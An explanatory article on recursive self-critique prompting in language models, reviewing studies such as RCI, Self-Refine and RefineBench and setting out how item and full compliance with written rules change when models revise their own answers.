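# Recursive self-critique and compliance with written guidelines in language models

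## What is recursive self-critique, and how is compliance measured?

Recursive self-critique is a prompting method in which a language model drafts an answer, looks for faults in it, rewrites it, and can then repeat the process on the new version. It needs no retraining, only further prompts to the same model. People have tried it on arithmetic, code and prose. One common use is compliance, where the model looks for breaches of written rules that the answer must follow.

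The set of rules is called the specification. Developers publish specifications for their models, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, and a business that uses a model usually adds its own rules. In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 103 such rules for five settings, including children's stories, travel plans and programming help. They divided the rules into safety rules, which limit harmful content, and behavioural rules, which cover content, aims and format.

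A much smaller specification shows the same variety. Imagine a furniture shop that uses a language model to answer customers' emails and gives it six house rules:

1. The email has no more than 120 words.
2. The phrase "any inconvenience" does not appear.
3. The email ends with this sentence, copied exactly: "You can reach a person on our team every weekday from 9 to 5."
4. A customer who reports a fault within 30 days of delivery gets the offer of a full refund, except on made-to-order furniture, where the offer is a free repair.
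5. The email mentions no delivery or repair date that is absent from the order record.
6. The tone is friendly and never puts the blame on the customer.

A few lines of code can check rules 1 to 3. Checking rules 4 and 5 requires facts from the order record, and checking rule 6 requires judgement.

### The loop, step by step

The model first writes a draft using the customer's message, the order record and the rules. Suppose a customer reports, twelve days after delivery, that a made-to-order bookcase arrived with a split shelf. The draft is 140 words long, contains an apology for "any inconvenience" and offers a refund. It breaks rules 1, 2 and 4.

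Next, in the critique step, a second prompt contains the model's draft, the rules, and an instruction to list violations. Here the model lists the length and the banned phrase but misses the exception for made-to-order goods.

A third prompt then asks the model to revise the email using the critique. The model cuts the email to 115 words and removes the banned phrase. It also trims the closing sentence to save space, so that sentence no longer matches the wording in rule 3. One critique followed by one revision makes a round. After this round, the email breaks rules 3 and 4.

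The loop can now repeat on the new version until a stopping rule ends it. The simplest rule is a fixed number of rounds. Another is to let the model decide, as in a test on program code that *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) describes in full. In that test, the critique consisted of a list of findings, a plan for fixing them and a verdict of KEEP or REVISE. A rewrite followed only if the verdict was REVISE, and the model, acting as editor, had to follow the critique strictly. Two such rounds fixed formatting and surface errors but not the deeper ones.

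A loop that stops when the model accepts its own draft can end very early. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that one widely used version ended after a single critique on most questions because the model had accepted its first draft. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) reports that commercial systems in production also keep the loop short, settling on one or two passes.

"Recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that changes itself, is a different thing: a self-critique loop changes the answer and leaves the model as it was.

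### Two methods from 2023

Language models have reviewed their own output against written principles since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method for training a model on its own critiques. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of verbal feedback, describes Constitutional AI as the forerunner of the prompting methods introduced in 2023.

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced recursive criticism and improvement (RCI), which uses two short prompts. The first is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the second is "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer". Neither prompt indicates what the problem might be. In one example, the model had to add up the monthly earnings of a woman, her brother and their mother, but answered $30,000, which was the mother's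 earnings alone. The model wrote in its critique that the sum should include everybody, and then revised its answer to $45,000.

In explicit RCI, the model writes a critique, which is then included in the prompt for the revision. In implicit RCI, the model gets its earlier output with a reminder of something to take into account, and updates the output without writing a critique. Kim and colleagues used both in an agent that operates web pages, with explicit RCI for the overall plan and implicit RCI for each click or keystroke. In one task, the agent had to reply to an email with the text "Vel id at.", and implicit revision restored the full stop that the model's first attempt had left out. In another, the model had correctly chosen the "x" button to close a dialog box, but implicit revision changed its choice to the "OK" button.

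The results are dated, since they come from gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 as OpenAI offered them in early 2023. RCI raised the accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo on all eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions, including from 78.0% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. But these gains relied on an answer key. The loop ran at most twice and stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one, so a right answer was not revised further. When Kim and colleagues removed the key, GSM8K accuracy fell to 72.8%, and RCI did worse than a single unreviewed answer on seven of the eight sets. They attributed the loss to the model criticizing correct answers, a problem that soon became central to a dispute over whether self-correction works.

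On MiniWoB++, a set of small web exercises such as ticking boxes or forwarding an email, the agent beat the best earlier agents trained on human demonstrations by 37 percentage points, using only a handful of examples per task. The setting itself provided a check, because the agent could carry out only instructions in a fixed format. The model revised each instruction until it fitted that format, up to a limit of about three attempts.

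The other method, Self-Refine, came out within weeks of RCI. In *SELF-REFINE*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) also had a single model write, criticise and revise. The main difference is that RCI uses a general request to find problems, while Self-Refine's feedback prompt includes worked examples for the task. These show the model how to give specific, actionable feedback, which points to particular words or lines and proposes a concrete change. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, such feedback identifies the loop as the cause of the slowness and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2. Each revision prompt also includes all earlier drafts and feedback so the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The process runs for up to four rounds, and the feedback can include a score that determines when to stop.

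Madaan and colleagues tested this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and reported an average gain of about 20 points, but that average combines different kinds of scores. The largest gain was for GPT-4 in dialogue, from 25.4 to 74.6. These are the percentages of comparisons in which judges preferred the first and the refined version, respectively, so they add up to 100.

The task closest to rule-following was writing a sentence containing 20 to 30 prescribed words, on which GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%. The average score across the three models rose from 29.0 for the draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 after successive rounds, so more than half of the total gain came in the first round. On mathematics, the loop barely improved scores (92.9% to 93.1% for GPT-4). In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged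 the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics exceeded 5 points.

Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures by hand and traced most of them to the critique. Feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix accounted for 61%, and feedback that misidentified where the error was accounted for 33%. The other 6% came from poor revisions made in response to good feedback.

### Where the verdict comes from

In both papers, the outcome depended heavily on whether the model had help judging whether its output was correct. Unaided self-review is review in which the model has only the task, the rules and its own draft. An external check is a verdict from outside the reviewing model, such as one from a program, a test or a person. In the furniture shop example, a word counter and a comparison of the last sentence with the text of rule 3 would both count as external checks, and the comparison would have caught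 the trimmed closing line.

In *WinSyn* (2026), a system for generating test questions about business documents, a language model criticises each item against a written list of criteria, but a conventional program decides whether the item passes. If it fails, the model revises it, up to a set number of times. To lower the risk that a model endorses its own output, the designers gave the critic a different prompt from the writer and, where they could, a separate model call. Using a different language model as the critic falls between self-critique and a check by a conventional program. The critic did not write the draft, but its verdict is still a model's interpretation of the text and lacks the certainty of a word count.

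*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, concludes that a refinement loop is only as good as its source of feedback. Rereading can't reveal some errors at all. For example, a model that never receives the order record can't discover that the bookcase was made to order.

### Two measures of compliance

There are two natural ways to score answers against a specification. Item compliance is the share of individual rules that the answers obey. Full compliance is the share of answers that obey every rule at once. For m answers with n rules each:

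- item compliance = rules obeyed, counted over all answers ÷ (m × n)
- full compliance = answers that obey all n rules ÷ m

The bookcase email shows how much item compliance and full compliance can differ. The draft followed three of the six rules and the revision followed four, so item compliance rose from 50% to 67%. Full compliance was zero both times, and the revision still offered the customer a refund that the shop does not give.

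The gap between per-rule compliance and full compliance widens with the number of rules. If a model obeys each of ten rules 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that an answer obeys all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty rules it is about 36%. To reach 95% full compliance on ten rules, the model would have to obey each one about 99.5% of the time. If failures aren't independent, full compliance on ten rules at 95% each could range from 50%, when no two failures fall in the same answer, to 95%, when they all fall in the same answers.

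In practice, failures are fairly close to independent. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models 216 writing tasks with up to ten rules each, such as word counts, forbidden words and numbers of bullet points, and used a program to check each rule. The table below shows the results with ten rules, and its last column is the item figure raised to the tenth power.

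| Model | Item compliance | Full compliance | Full compliance if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 98% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 21% | 20% |

The multiplication works only with success rates measured while all the rules are in the prompt. When Harada and colleagues instead used rates measured with each rule alone in the prompt, the prediction for ten rules was off by 34 points on average. Models follow a rule less reliably when the prompt contains others. In a companion test on program code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time alongside five others.

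Models from 2026 show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve rules, again using only programs to check compliance. Across all prompts, GPT-5.5 did best, with 79.8% item compliance and 64.2% full compliance, while Claude 4.7 Opus reached 67.0% and 49.6%. GPT-5.5's full compliance fell below 50% at seven rules. Failures on different rules were only weakly correlated.

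Averages pooled across models and rules are not reliable estimates of one model's compliance with one specification. Across all 15 models, prompts with eight rules had an item compliance of about 41% and a full compliance of 5.7%. If each rule had an independent 41% chance of being followed, full compliance would be less than 0.1%. The difference probably arises because the pool mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones.

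Both measures leave some choices open, such as how to treat a rule that doesn't apply to the case. Rule 4, for example, doesn't apply to a question about opening hours. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) excluded such rules when scoring coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. Item compliance for the 12 models ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest.

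They also noticed that a model may comply with a rule by coincidence, because it would have done the same without the rule. Rule 6 is probably an example, since chat models tend to be polite anyway. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that went against their usual behavior than they did overall.

A compliance score can also weight some rules more heavily than others. Zhang and colleagues gave an answer zero if it broke any safety rule. Otherwise it got 0.3 points plus up to 0.7 more, in proportion to the behavioural rules it obeyed. The furniture shop might want something similar, since a wrong refund costs it money and an answer that runs five words too long does not.

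The choice of scorer can distort the result more than any other choice. Huang and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.2 for most of their verdicts because code could not determine them. Harada and colleagues used only rules that a program could check, but also tried a language model as judge for comparison. On tasks with ten rules, the program found full compliance in 21% of answers, while GPT-4o found it in 66%.

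## When does a second look help, and when does it do harm?

The case for self-critique is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Computer scientists often illustrate this with satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x4 is false", and the solver has to set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the clauses one at a time.

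Rule-following is partly like this. A model writing the bookcase email has to satisfy six rules at once while answering the customer. A reviewer can check the rules one at a time by counting the words, looking for the banned phrase, and comparing the last sentence with rule 3. This could catch breaches in the draft.

In a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues describe the hypothesis behind the simplest form of self-correction as "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them". The hypothesis can fail because a model that misreads a rule while writing may misread it again while reviewing, and may be biased towards its own work. Even when the critique is accurate, the rewrite can break rules that the draft obeyed.

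### The arithmetic of a round

Let p be item compliance before a round. The repair rate a is the probability that the round fixes a broken rule, and the damage rate b is the probability that it breaks an obeyed one. After the round, item compliance is

new p = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The term p(1 − b) is the share of rules obeyed both before and after the round, and (1 − p)a is the share that were broken and the round fixed. In the bookcase email, the round fixed two of three broken rules and broke one of three obeyed rules, so a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. With p = 0.5, the formula gives 0.67, which matches a direct count.

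If both rates stay constant over further rounds, compliance stops changing when repairs and damage cancel out. That happens when (1 − p)a = pb, which gives

limit = a / (a + b)

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − a − b. The limit doesn't depend on the starting value, so good and bad drafts move towards the same level.

Suppose a = 0.30 and b = 0.03. The limit is then 0.30/0.33, or about 0.91. The table shows what happens to a model whose drafts obey 70% of the rules and to one whose drafts obey 95%, with ten rules per answer.

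| | Item compliance, weaker drafts | Full compliance, weaker drafts | Item compliance, stronger drafts | Full compliance, stronger drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 70.0% | 2.8% | 95.0% | 59.9% |
| After round 1 | 76.9% | 7.2% | 93.7% | 51.9% |
| After round 2 | 81.5% | 13.0% | 92.7% | 47.1% |
| After round 3 | 84.6% | 18.8% | 92.1% | 44.1% |
| Limit | 90.9% | 38.6% | 90.9% | 38.6% |

The share of stronger drafts that obey every rule falls by eight percentage points after one round, even though the loop is ten times as likely to fix a given broken rule as to break a given obeyed one. These drafts contain 19 obeyed rules for every broken one, so the loop has many more chances to break a rule than to fix one. Each obeyed rule has a 97% chance of still being obeyed after a round, so an answer that obeys all ten has only a 0.97^10 chance, about 74%, of still obeying them all.

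The full-compliance figures assume that failures on different rules are independent and that every rule has the same rates. Review could violate the first assumption, because one poor rewrite may break several rules in the same answer. The failures would then be concentrated in fewer answers, and full compliance would drop less than the table shows.

A round raises item compliance only if a/b, the ratio of the repair rate to the damage rate, is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of items that already comply. Reitich (2026) derives the same condition for any extra model call in *Correction and Corruption* and points out that the required ratio rises steeply with p. Repair has to be 3 times as likely as damage when 75% of the answers are already right, and 19 times as likely at 95%. At 95%, a damage rate above 1/19, or 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if every wrong answer is repaired.

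Two results from Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show how much a model's initial accuracy matters. Zhang asked 29 open-weight models to revise their answers to test questions without outside help. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers on GM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and Llama-3.1-70B corrected the same share on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5.4% for the larger model. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the larger model's fell by 1.1, because the smaller model started at 17% accuracy and the larger at 89%, so the smaller model had far more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose.

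### What the two rates are made of

To repair a rule, the loop normally has to notice the violation and then fix it. If the critique flags a broken rule with probability d, and the revision then fixes it with probability f, the repair rate is

a = d × f

A repair rate (a) of 0.30 could come from a critic that detects 40% of violations and a reviser that fixes 75% of those. A better reviser could then raise a to 0.40 at most. This calculation ignores violations that the critique missed but the reviser fixed by chance.

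Damage comes from false alarms and from careless rewriting. Let g be the probability that the critique flags a rule that the draft in fact obeys, h the probability that the revision then breaks it, and k the probability that the revision breaks an obeyed rule that nobody had questioned:

b = g × h + (1 − g) × k

With g = 0.04, h = 0.50 and k = 0.01, this comes to about 0.03. In the bookcase email, overlooking the exception for made-to-order furniture was a failure of detection. Trimming the closing sentence was careless rewriting, since the critique included no objection to that sentence.

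*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly splits self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. It also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. If that is right, a falls as p rises, and good drafts gain even less from review than they would if the rates were constant.

The formula is exact for a single round when a and b come from that same round. Its predictions for later rounds depend on the rates holding steady. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. In another experiment, they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B at values from 0%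 to 100%, and it converged on the same final level each time. Their loop fed only the latest answer into each round and asked the question again. In a compliance loop, the violations left after a round may be the hardest to fix, in which case a would fall and progress would end sooner.

The rates also depend on the prompt. Reitich had a model revise 357 working programs, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material from another model, it broke 100. Yang and colleagues found that when they repeatedly asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy fell with every round toward a limit below its starting accuracy. Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered accuracy on average, the neutral prompt least. Prompts that pressed the model to switch its answer added more errors than corrections.

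If the damage rate b is zero, item compliance approaches 100% for any repair rate a above zero. An external check can bring b close to zero by blocking changes to items that already pass. With a = 0.30 and b = 0, five rounds would raise item compliance from 70% to 95%.

### An early example from web tasks

A 2023 test of RCI provides an early illustration. Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, varied the number of review rounds in an RCI agent on simple web exercises. They worked with OpenAI's models of mid-2023, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. As in the original RCI agent, explicit critique applied to the overall plan and implicit review to each action. These are the success rates with three implicit reviews per action, the recommended setting:

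| Task | No explicit critique | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| click-button | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| click-checkboxes | 87% | 97% | 94% |
| click-dialog | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| click-link | 98% | 89% | 91% |
| click-option | 79% | 56% | 73% |
| click-scroll-list | 84% | 78% | 85% |

On click-button, the agent never failed without explicit critique, so adding it could only do damage. Success fell to 87%, which implies a damage rate of about 13%. A round of critique helped with ticking the right checkboxes, where the agent had more room to improve. But the starting success rate doesn't fully explain the effect of critique. Click-dialog also started at 100% and lost nothing, while click-option started at 79% and fell by 23 points.

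The partial recovery on click-option is also hard to explain with the simple model. With constant rates, success can fall and then rise again only if a and b sum to more than 1, which would mean that each review tends to reverse the outcome. Differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance. Furuta and colleagues concluded that the number of rounds might need adjusting for each task.

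### The dispute over self-correction

The 2023 papers on RCI and Self-Refine were optimistic about self-correction. That October, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that much of the apparent gain came from how researchers had set up the tests.

One problem was that RCI used an answer key to stop the loop. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with such a key. Without the key, a single round cut its accuracy to 38.1%. Wrong options in this test often look plausible, and Huang and colleagues suspected that asking the model to find problems pushed it towards another option. GPT-4 lost less accuracy but still fell on GSM8K, from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 lost accuracy with each of three feedback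 prompts.

Reitich later worked out how many answers GPT-4 could have repaired and spoiled during review. The model had 191 of 200 answers right before review and 183 after one round, so it spoiled eight more answers than it repaired. Since only nine answers were wrong to begin with, it must have spoiled between 8 and 17, a damage rate of 4% to 9%, while the repair rate could be anything from zero to 100%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that is good at fixing errors but had too few to fix. The run with the answer key is more informative about repair because the procedure never revised a right answer. The score rose from 191 to 195, so GPT-4 must have repaired four of its nine errors.

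Each round of self-critique also takes extra model calls, which a user could use to generate fresh answers instead. Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over nine independent answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 88.2% accuracy on GSM8K, while a debate between copies of the model, which also used nine answers, reached 83.0%.

Their criticism of prompt design matters most for compliance. In the Self-Refine task with prescribed words, the original first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include all of them, whereas the feedback step asked the model to look for missing words. Huang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to the first prompt and ran the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

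| First prompt | Words covered in draft | Words covered after self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| With an explicit instruction to use all the words | 81.8% | 75.1% |

A clearer instruction improved the drafts more than the whole self-critique loop did, and it took one model call instead of seven. Applying the loop to these better drafts made them worse. A test of self-critique therefore has to put the complete specification in the first prompt. Otherwise, the gain may come only from telling the model a rule it had not seen.

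Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They accepted that self-correction might improve style or safety, since models may be better at judging whether a response is inappropriate than at finding errors in their own reasoning.

Kamoi and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by sorting the experiments. They called a test unrealistic if it used information that a real application wouldn't have, such as the right answers, and unfair if it began with needlessly poor drafts. After excluding these tests, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables models to correct themselves on general tasks. Correction worked when reliable external feedback was available, or after large-scale training in self-correction. They identified generating feedback as the bottleneck. They also made an exception for tasks unusually suited to self-correction, for example because the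 response splits into parts that a model can check separately. A list of written rules may split the task in a similar way.

### People and models revising the same answers

In July 2026, Tao, Friedland and colleagues at Amazon published *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, a direct comparison of how people and models revise answers. People and models answered each item, then saw it again with an earlier answer that they could keep or change. The earlier answer could be their own or come from another person or model. They received no further information.

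The study used three tasks. Participants estimated the rating from 1 to 10 that accompanied each of 908 film reviews, picked which of four explanations matched a given answer for 709 mathematics items, and answered 250 questions about the timing and order of events. The people were crowdworkers without special expertise, and the designers aimed for five workers per item. The five main models date from 2024 and early 2025.

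| | Film ratings, mean squared error (lower is better) | Mathematics, accuracy | Order of events, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
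| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |

On a second look, people improved on all three tasks, while every model got worse at film ratings and changed little on the other two. People started with a much larger error on the film ratings, which left them more room to improve. But the three best annotators started level with Claude, at 1.60, and still cut their error to 1.21.

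Tao and colleagues also compared revision with a fresh attempt in which the model didn't see its earlier answer, repeating each condition ten times. On film ratings, revision was significantly worse for all five models. On the other tasks, it made no detectable difference except for Claude, whose score fell by 2.0 points in mathematics and rose by 1.8 points on the order of events. Tao and colleagues write that revision never produced a significant gain, but their table of statistical tests marks the 1.8-point gain as significant.

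In mathematics, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to recognize their mistakes. The arithmetic above helps explain why this had so little effect. DeepSeek-R1 had about 18 right answers for every wrong one, so to break even it had to be about 18 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Any change to a right answer does harm, but changing a wrong one helps only if the new answer is correct.

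The researchers told the models whether each mathematics answer was right or wrong, to separate noticing errors from fixing them. With three options left, a random guess would correct a third of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, Claude 37%, GPT-4o 33%, and Llama and Mistral only 17%. The feedback also helped the models keep at least 97% of their right answers, which accounted for most of its benefit to the weaker models.

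Part of the loss on film ratings came from the prompt, which presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and the loss shrank but didn't disappear. Newer models did not improve on the mathematics task under the original type of prompt. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

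Results from late 2026 are more mixed. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulator invalidate a recommendation based on it. When asked to review its first choices, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 errors and introduced 10. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two.

### Does revision need outside information?

Tao and colleagues explain their results with an argument from information theory: without external information, revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer. Let X be the task, D the draft and Y the right answer, and let H stand for uncertainty in bits. The model produced D from X, its stored knowledge and some random choices. If its knowledge counts as part of X, the draft contains no further information about Y, and so

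H(Y | X, D) = H(Y | X)

The equation holds for an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion that follows from X. Real models and people do a limited amount of computation, so a second look can help them without new information, by letting them draw conclusions they missed the first time. The crowdworkers in the study improved even though they also got only the item and an earlier answer.

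For compliance, Y is whether draft D obeys rule R. With a rule like the word limit, the draft and the rule fully determine Y, so H(Y | D, R) is zero before the review begins. A 140-word email breaks a 120-word limit whether or not anyone has counted, and counting takes work but no outside facts.

SAT problems are well suited to testing self-correction because each formula contains everything needed to check a solution. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models 234 such problems, then told them to verify their solutions clause by clause without outside help. Review removed about 66% of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%.

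The same study included multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, many of which depend on specialist knowledge that the question doesn't supply. Its counts of changed answers yield these repair and damage rates:

| Model | Repair, SAT | Damage, SAT | Repair, exam | Damage, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
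| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro Preview for SAT, 2.5 Pro for the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On the exam, four of the five models overturned more than half of their right answers. Their scores still rose slightly because they had few right answers to lose. These damage rates are based on small samples, with only 22 right answers for Claude Haiku. Taken at face value, they imply that Haiku's limit is about 14% on the exam, compared with 100% on SAT.

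Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern across 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle. Review tended to help more with the kinds that two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). After review, scores rose 16 points on logic grid puzzles but fell 4 points on film recommendations. The study didn't compare review with a second independent attempt, so some of the gain may come simply from extra computation. Even a gain from extra computation would count against the claim that a model needs outside information to improve.

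Having all the necessary information isn't enough for revision to help. The mathematics items in the Amazon study also contained what a solver needed, but revision achieved almost nothing there. The SAT prompt laid out a procedure simpler than solving the problem, whereas the Amazon prompt asked for little more than a second opinion. This suggests that reviewing against a written specification works better when a reviewer can turn its rules into short, definite checks.

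The information argument does apply when the right answer depends on a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the model's knowledge. A film review only hints at the score its writer chose, so rereading it can't show whether the score was a 7 or an 8. The furniture shop's rule about a friendly tone is partly like this, if the real test is what the manager would accept. More rounds of critique won't reveal the manager's standard, but including a few approved and rejected emails in the prompt would reveal some of it.

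## How much does review against the written rules add?

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much written rules help a reviewer by running the same self-critique loop on exam questions with and without the rules. The models saw the rules only after writing their drafts, so the results support review against written rules less strongly than they appear to. In tests where the first prompt already contains the rules, review adds much less, and it makes some models' answers worse.

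### Review with and without a checklist

RefineBench has 1,000 problems. Almost half are in mathematics or statistics, and the rest include law essays from the California Bar Exam and humanities essays set by South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions, such as whether the answer defines a certain quantity or reaches a certain conclusion.

GPT-4.1 marked every item, and it agreed with human experts on 90% of the items in a sample. If the disagreements are independent, GPT-4.1 and the experts would agree on all ten items in only about 35% of answers, so the full-compliance figures are rough. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable because the same model marked all of them.

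The researchers tested 34 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model had up to five turns, meaning a draft and four revisions, with no separate critique step. The prompt told the model to continue refining its previous response, or to reply with a stop marker if nothing was left to refine. Lee and colleagues varied what else the prompt contained:

- **No checklist:** nothing else.
- **Full checklist:** every item, without saying which ones the answer had failed.
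- **Failures named:** the items that GPT-4.1 had marked as failed, reworded as instructions.

Only the last of these includes an external check. Lee and colleagues tried the full checklist on two models, with these results for full compliance:

| Model and prompt | Draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no checklist | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.3% |
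| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, failures named | 29.5% | 76.4% | 87.9% | 92.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no checklist | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, full checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, failures named | 4.7% | 43.2% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 69.7% |

Without the checklist, revision barely changed full compliance, with results ranging from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6 across all the models. A few models improved more in a single field. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, gained 7.8 points in law. On average, models stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, although most of their answers still failed at least one item.

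The full checklist raised Gemini's score by 46 points and Llama's by 44, nearly all of it in the first revision. Naming the failed items made little difference in that revision. It gave Gemini an extra 6 points, while Llama did slightly better with the plain checklist. It mattered more over the next three revisions, when Gemini gained 18 points with its failures named, compared with 5 with the plain checklist, and Llama gained 27, compared with 3.

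Claude Opus 4.1 improved the most when GPT-4.1 named its failures, rising from 18.7% to 98.4%. Without a checklist, it reached 20.8%. However, GPT-4.1 also gave the final mark, so some of these answers may have passed without meeting an expert's standard. Small models improved less, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 1.4% to 30.1%.

The gain also depends on how complete the list is. When the researchers gave feedback on only half of the checklist, models fixed the items in that half but still did poorly on the rest. A reviewer given only five of the furniture shop's six rules is unlikely to work out the sixth.

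### Repairs and damage, item by item

Full compliance doesn't always show how revision affects individual items. After revision without the checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro's full compliance rose by 1.8 points, while its item compliance fell from 72.5% to 71.4%. DeepSeek-R1's full compliance barely changed, from 8.1% to 7.9%, but its item compliance fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. Most of the newly failed items must have been in answers that already failed at least one item, where another failure doesn't affect full compliance.

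Lee and colleagues tracked how DeepSeek-R1's items changed with each revision. The first four columns below are their figures, and the repair and damage rates are calculated from them.

| | Obeyed before and after | Repaired | Damaged | Broken before and after | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 1 | 42.7% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 53.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Revision 2 | 25.0% | 8.1% | 19.1% | 47.8% | 14% | 43% |

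The figures only make sense as shares of all checklist items, although the paper describes them as shares of responses. The items obeyed before the first revision add up to 42.7 + 2.6 = 45.3%, which is close to the model's item compliance of 44.8% and far from its full compliance of 8.1%. The revision repaired 1.4% of all items, so the repair rate is 1.4 / 54.7 = 2.6% of the items that were broken. It damaged 2.6% of all items, so the damage rate is 2.6 / 45.3 = 5.7% of the items that were obeyed.

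With these rates, the formula for repeated rounds predicts that item compliance will fall slowly, to about 41% after four revisions, and approach a limit of about 31%, well below where the drafts started. Compliance actually fell much faster because both rates jumped in the second revision, when the model broke 43% of the items it had been obeying. It then settled at around 34%. The assumption of constant rates clearly fails here, even though the predicted limit is close to the final result.

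DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned less once it had a draft. Its reasoning became 70% shorter after the first turn, and it used phrases associated with checking and self-correction much less often. In one example from the third turn, it mainly confirmed that its existing solution was consistent. The reduced reasoning could explain why its revisions fixed so little, but not why they made so much worse. The damage may have come from leaving out steps that earlier versions had included, since the judge marked only the latest version.

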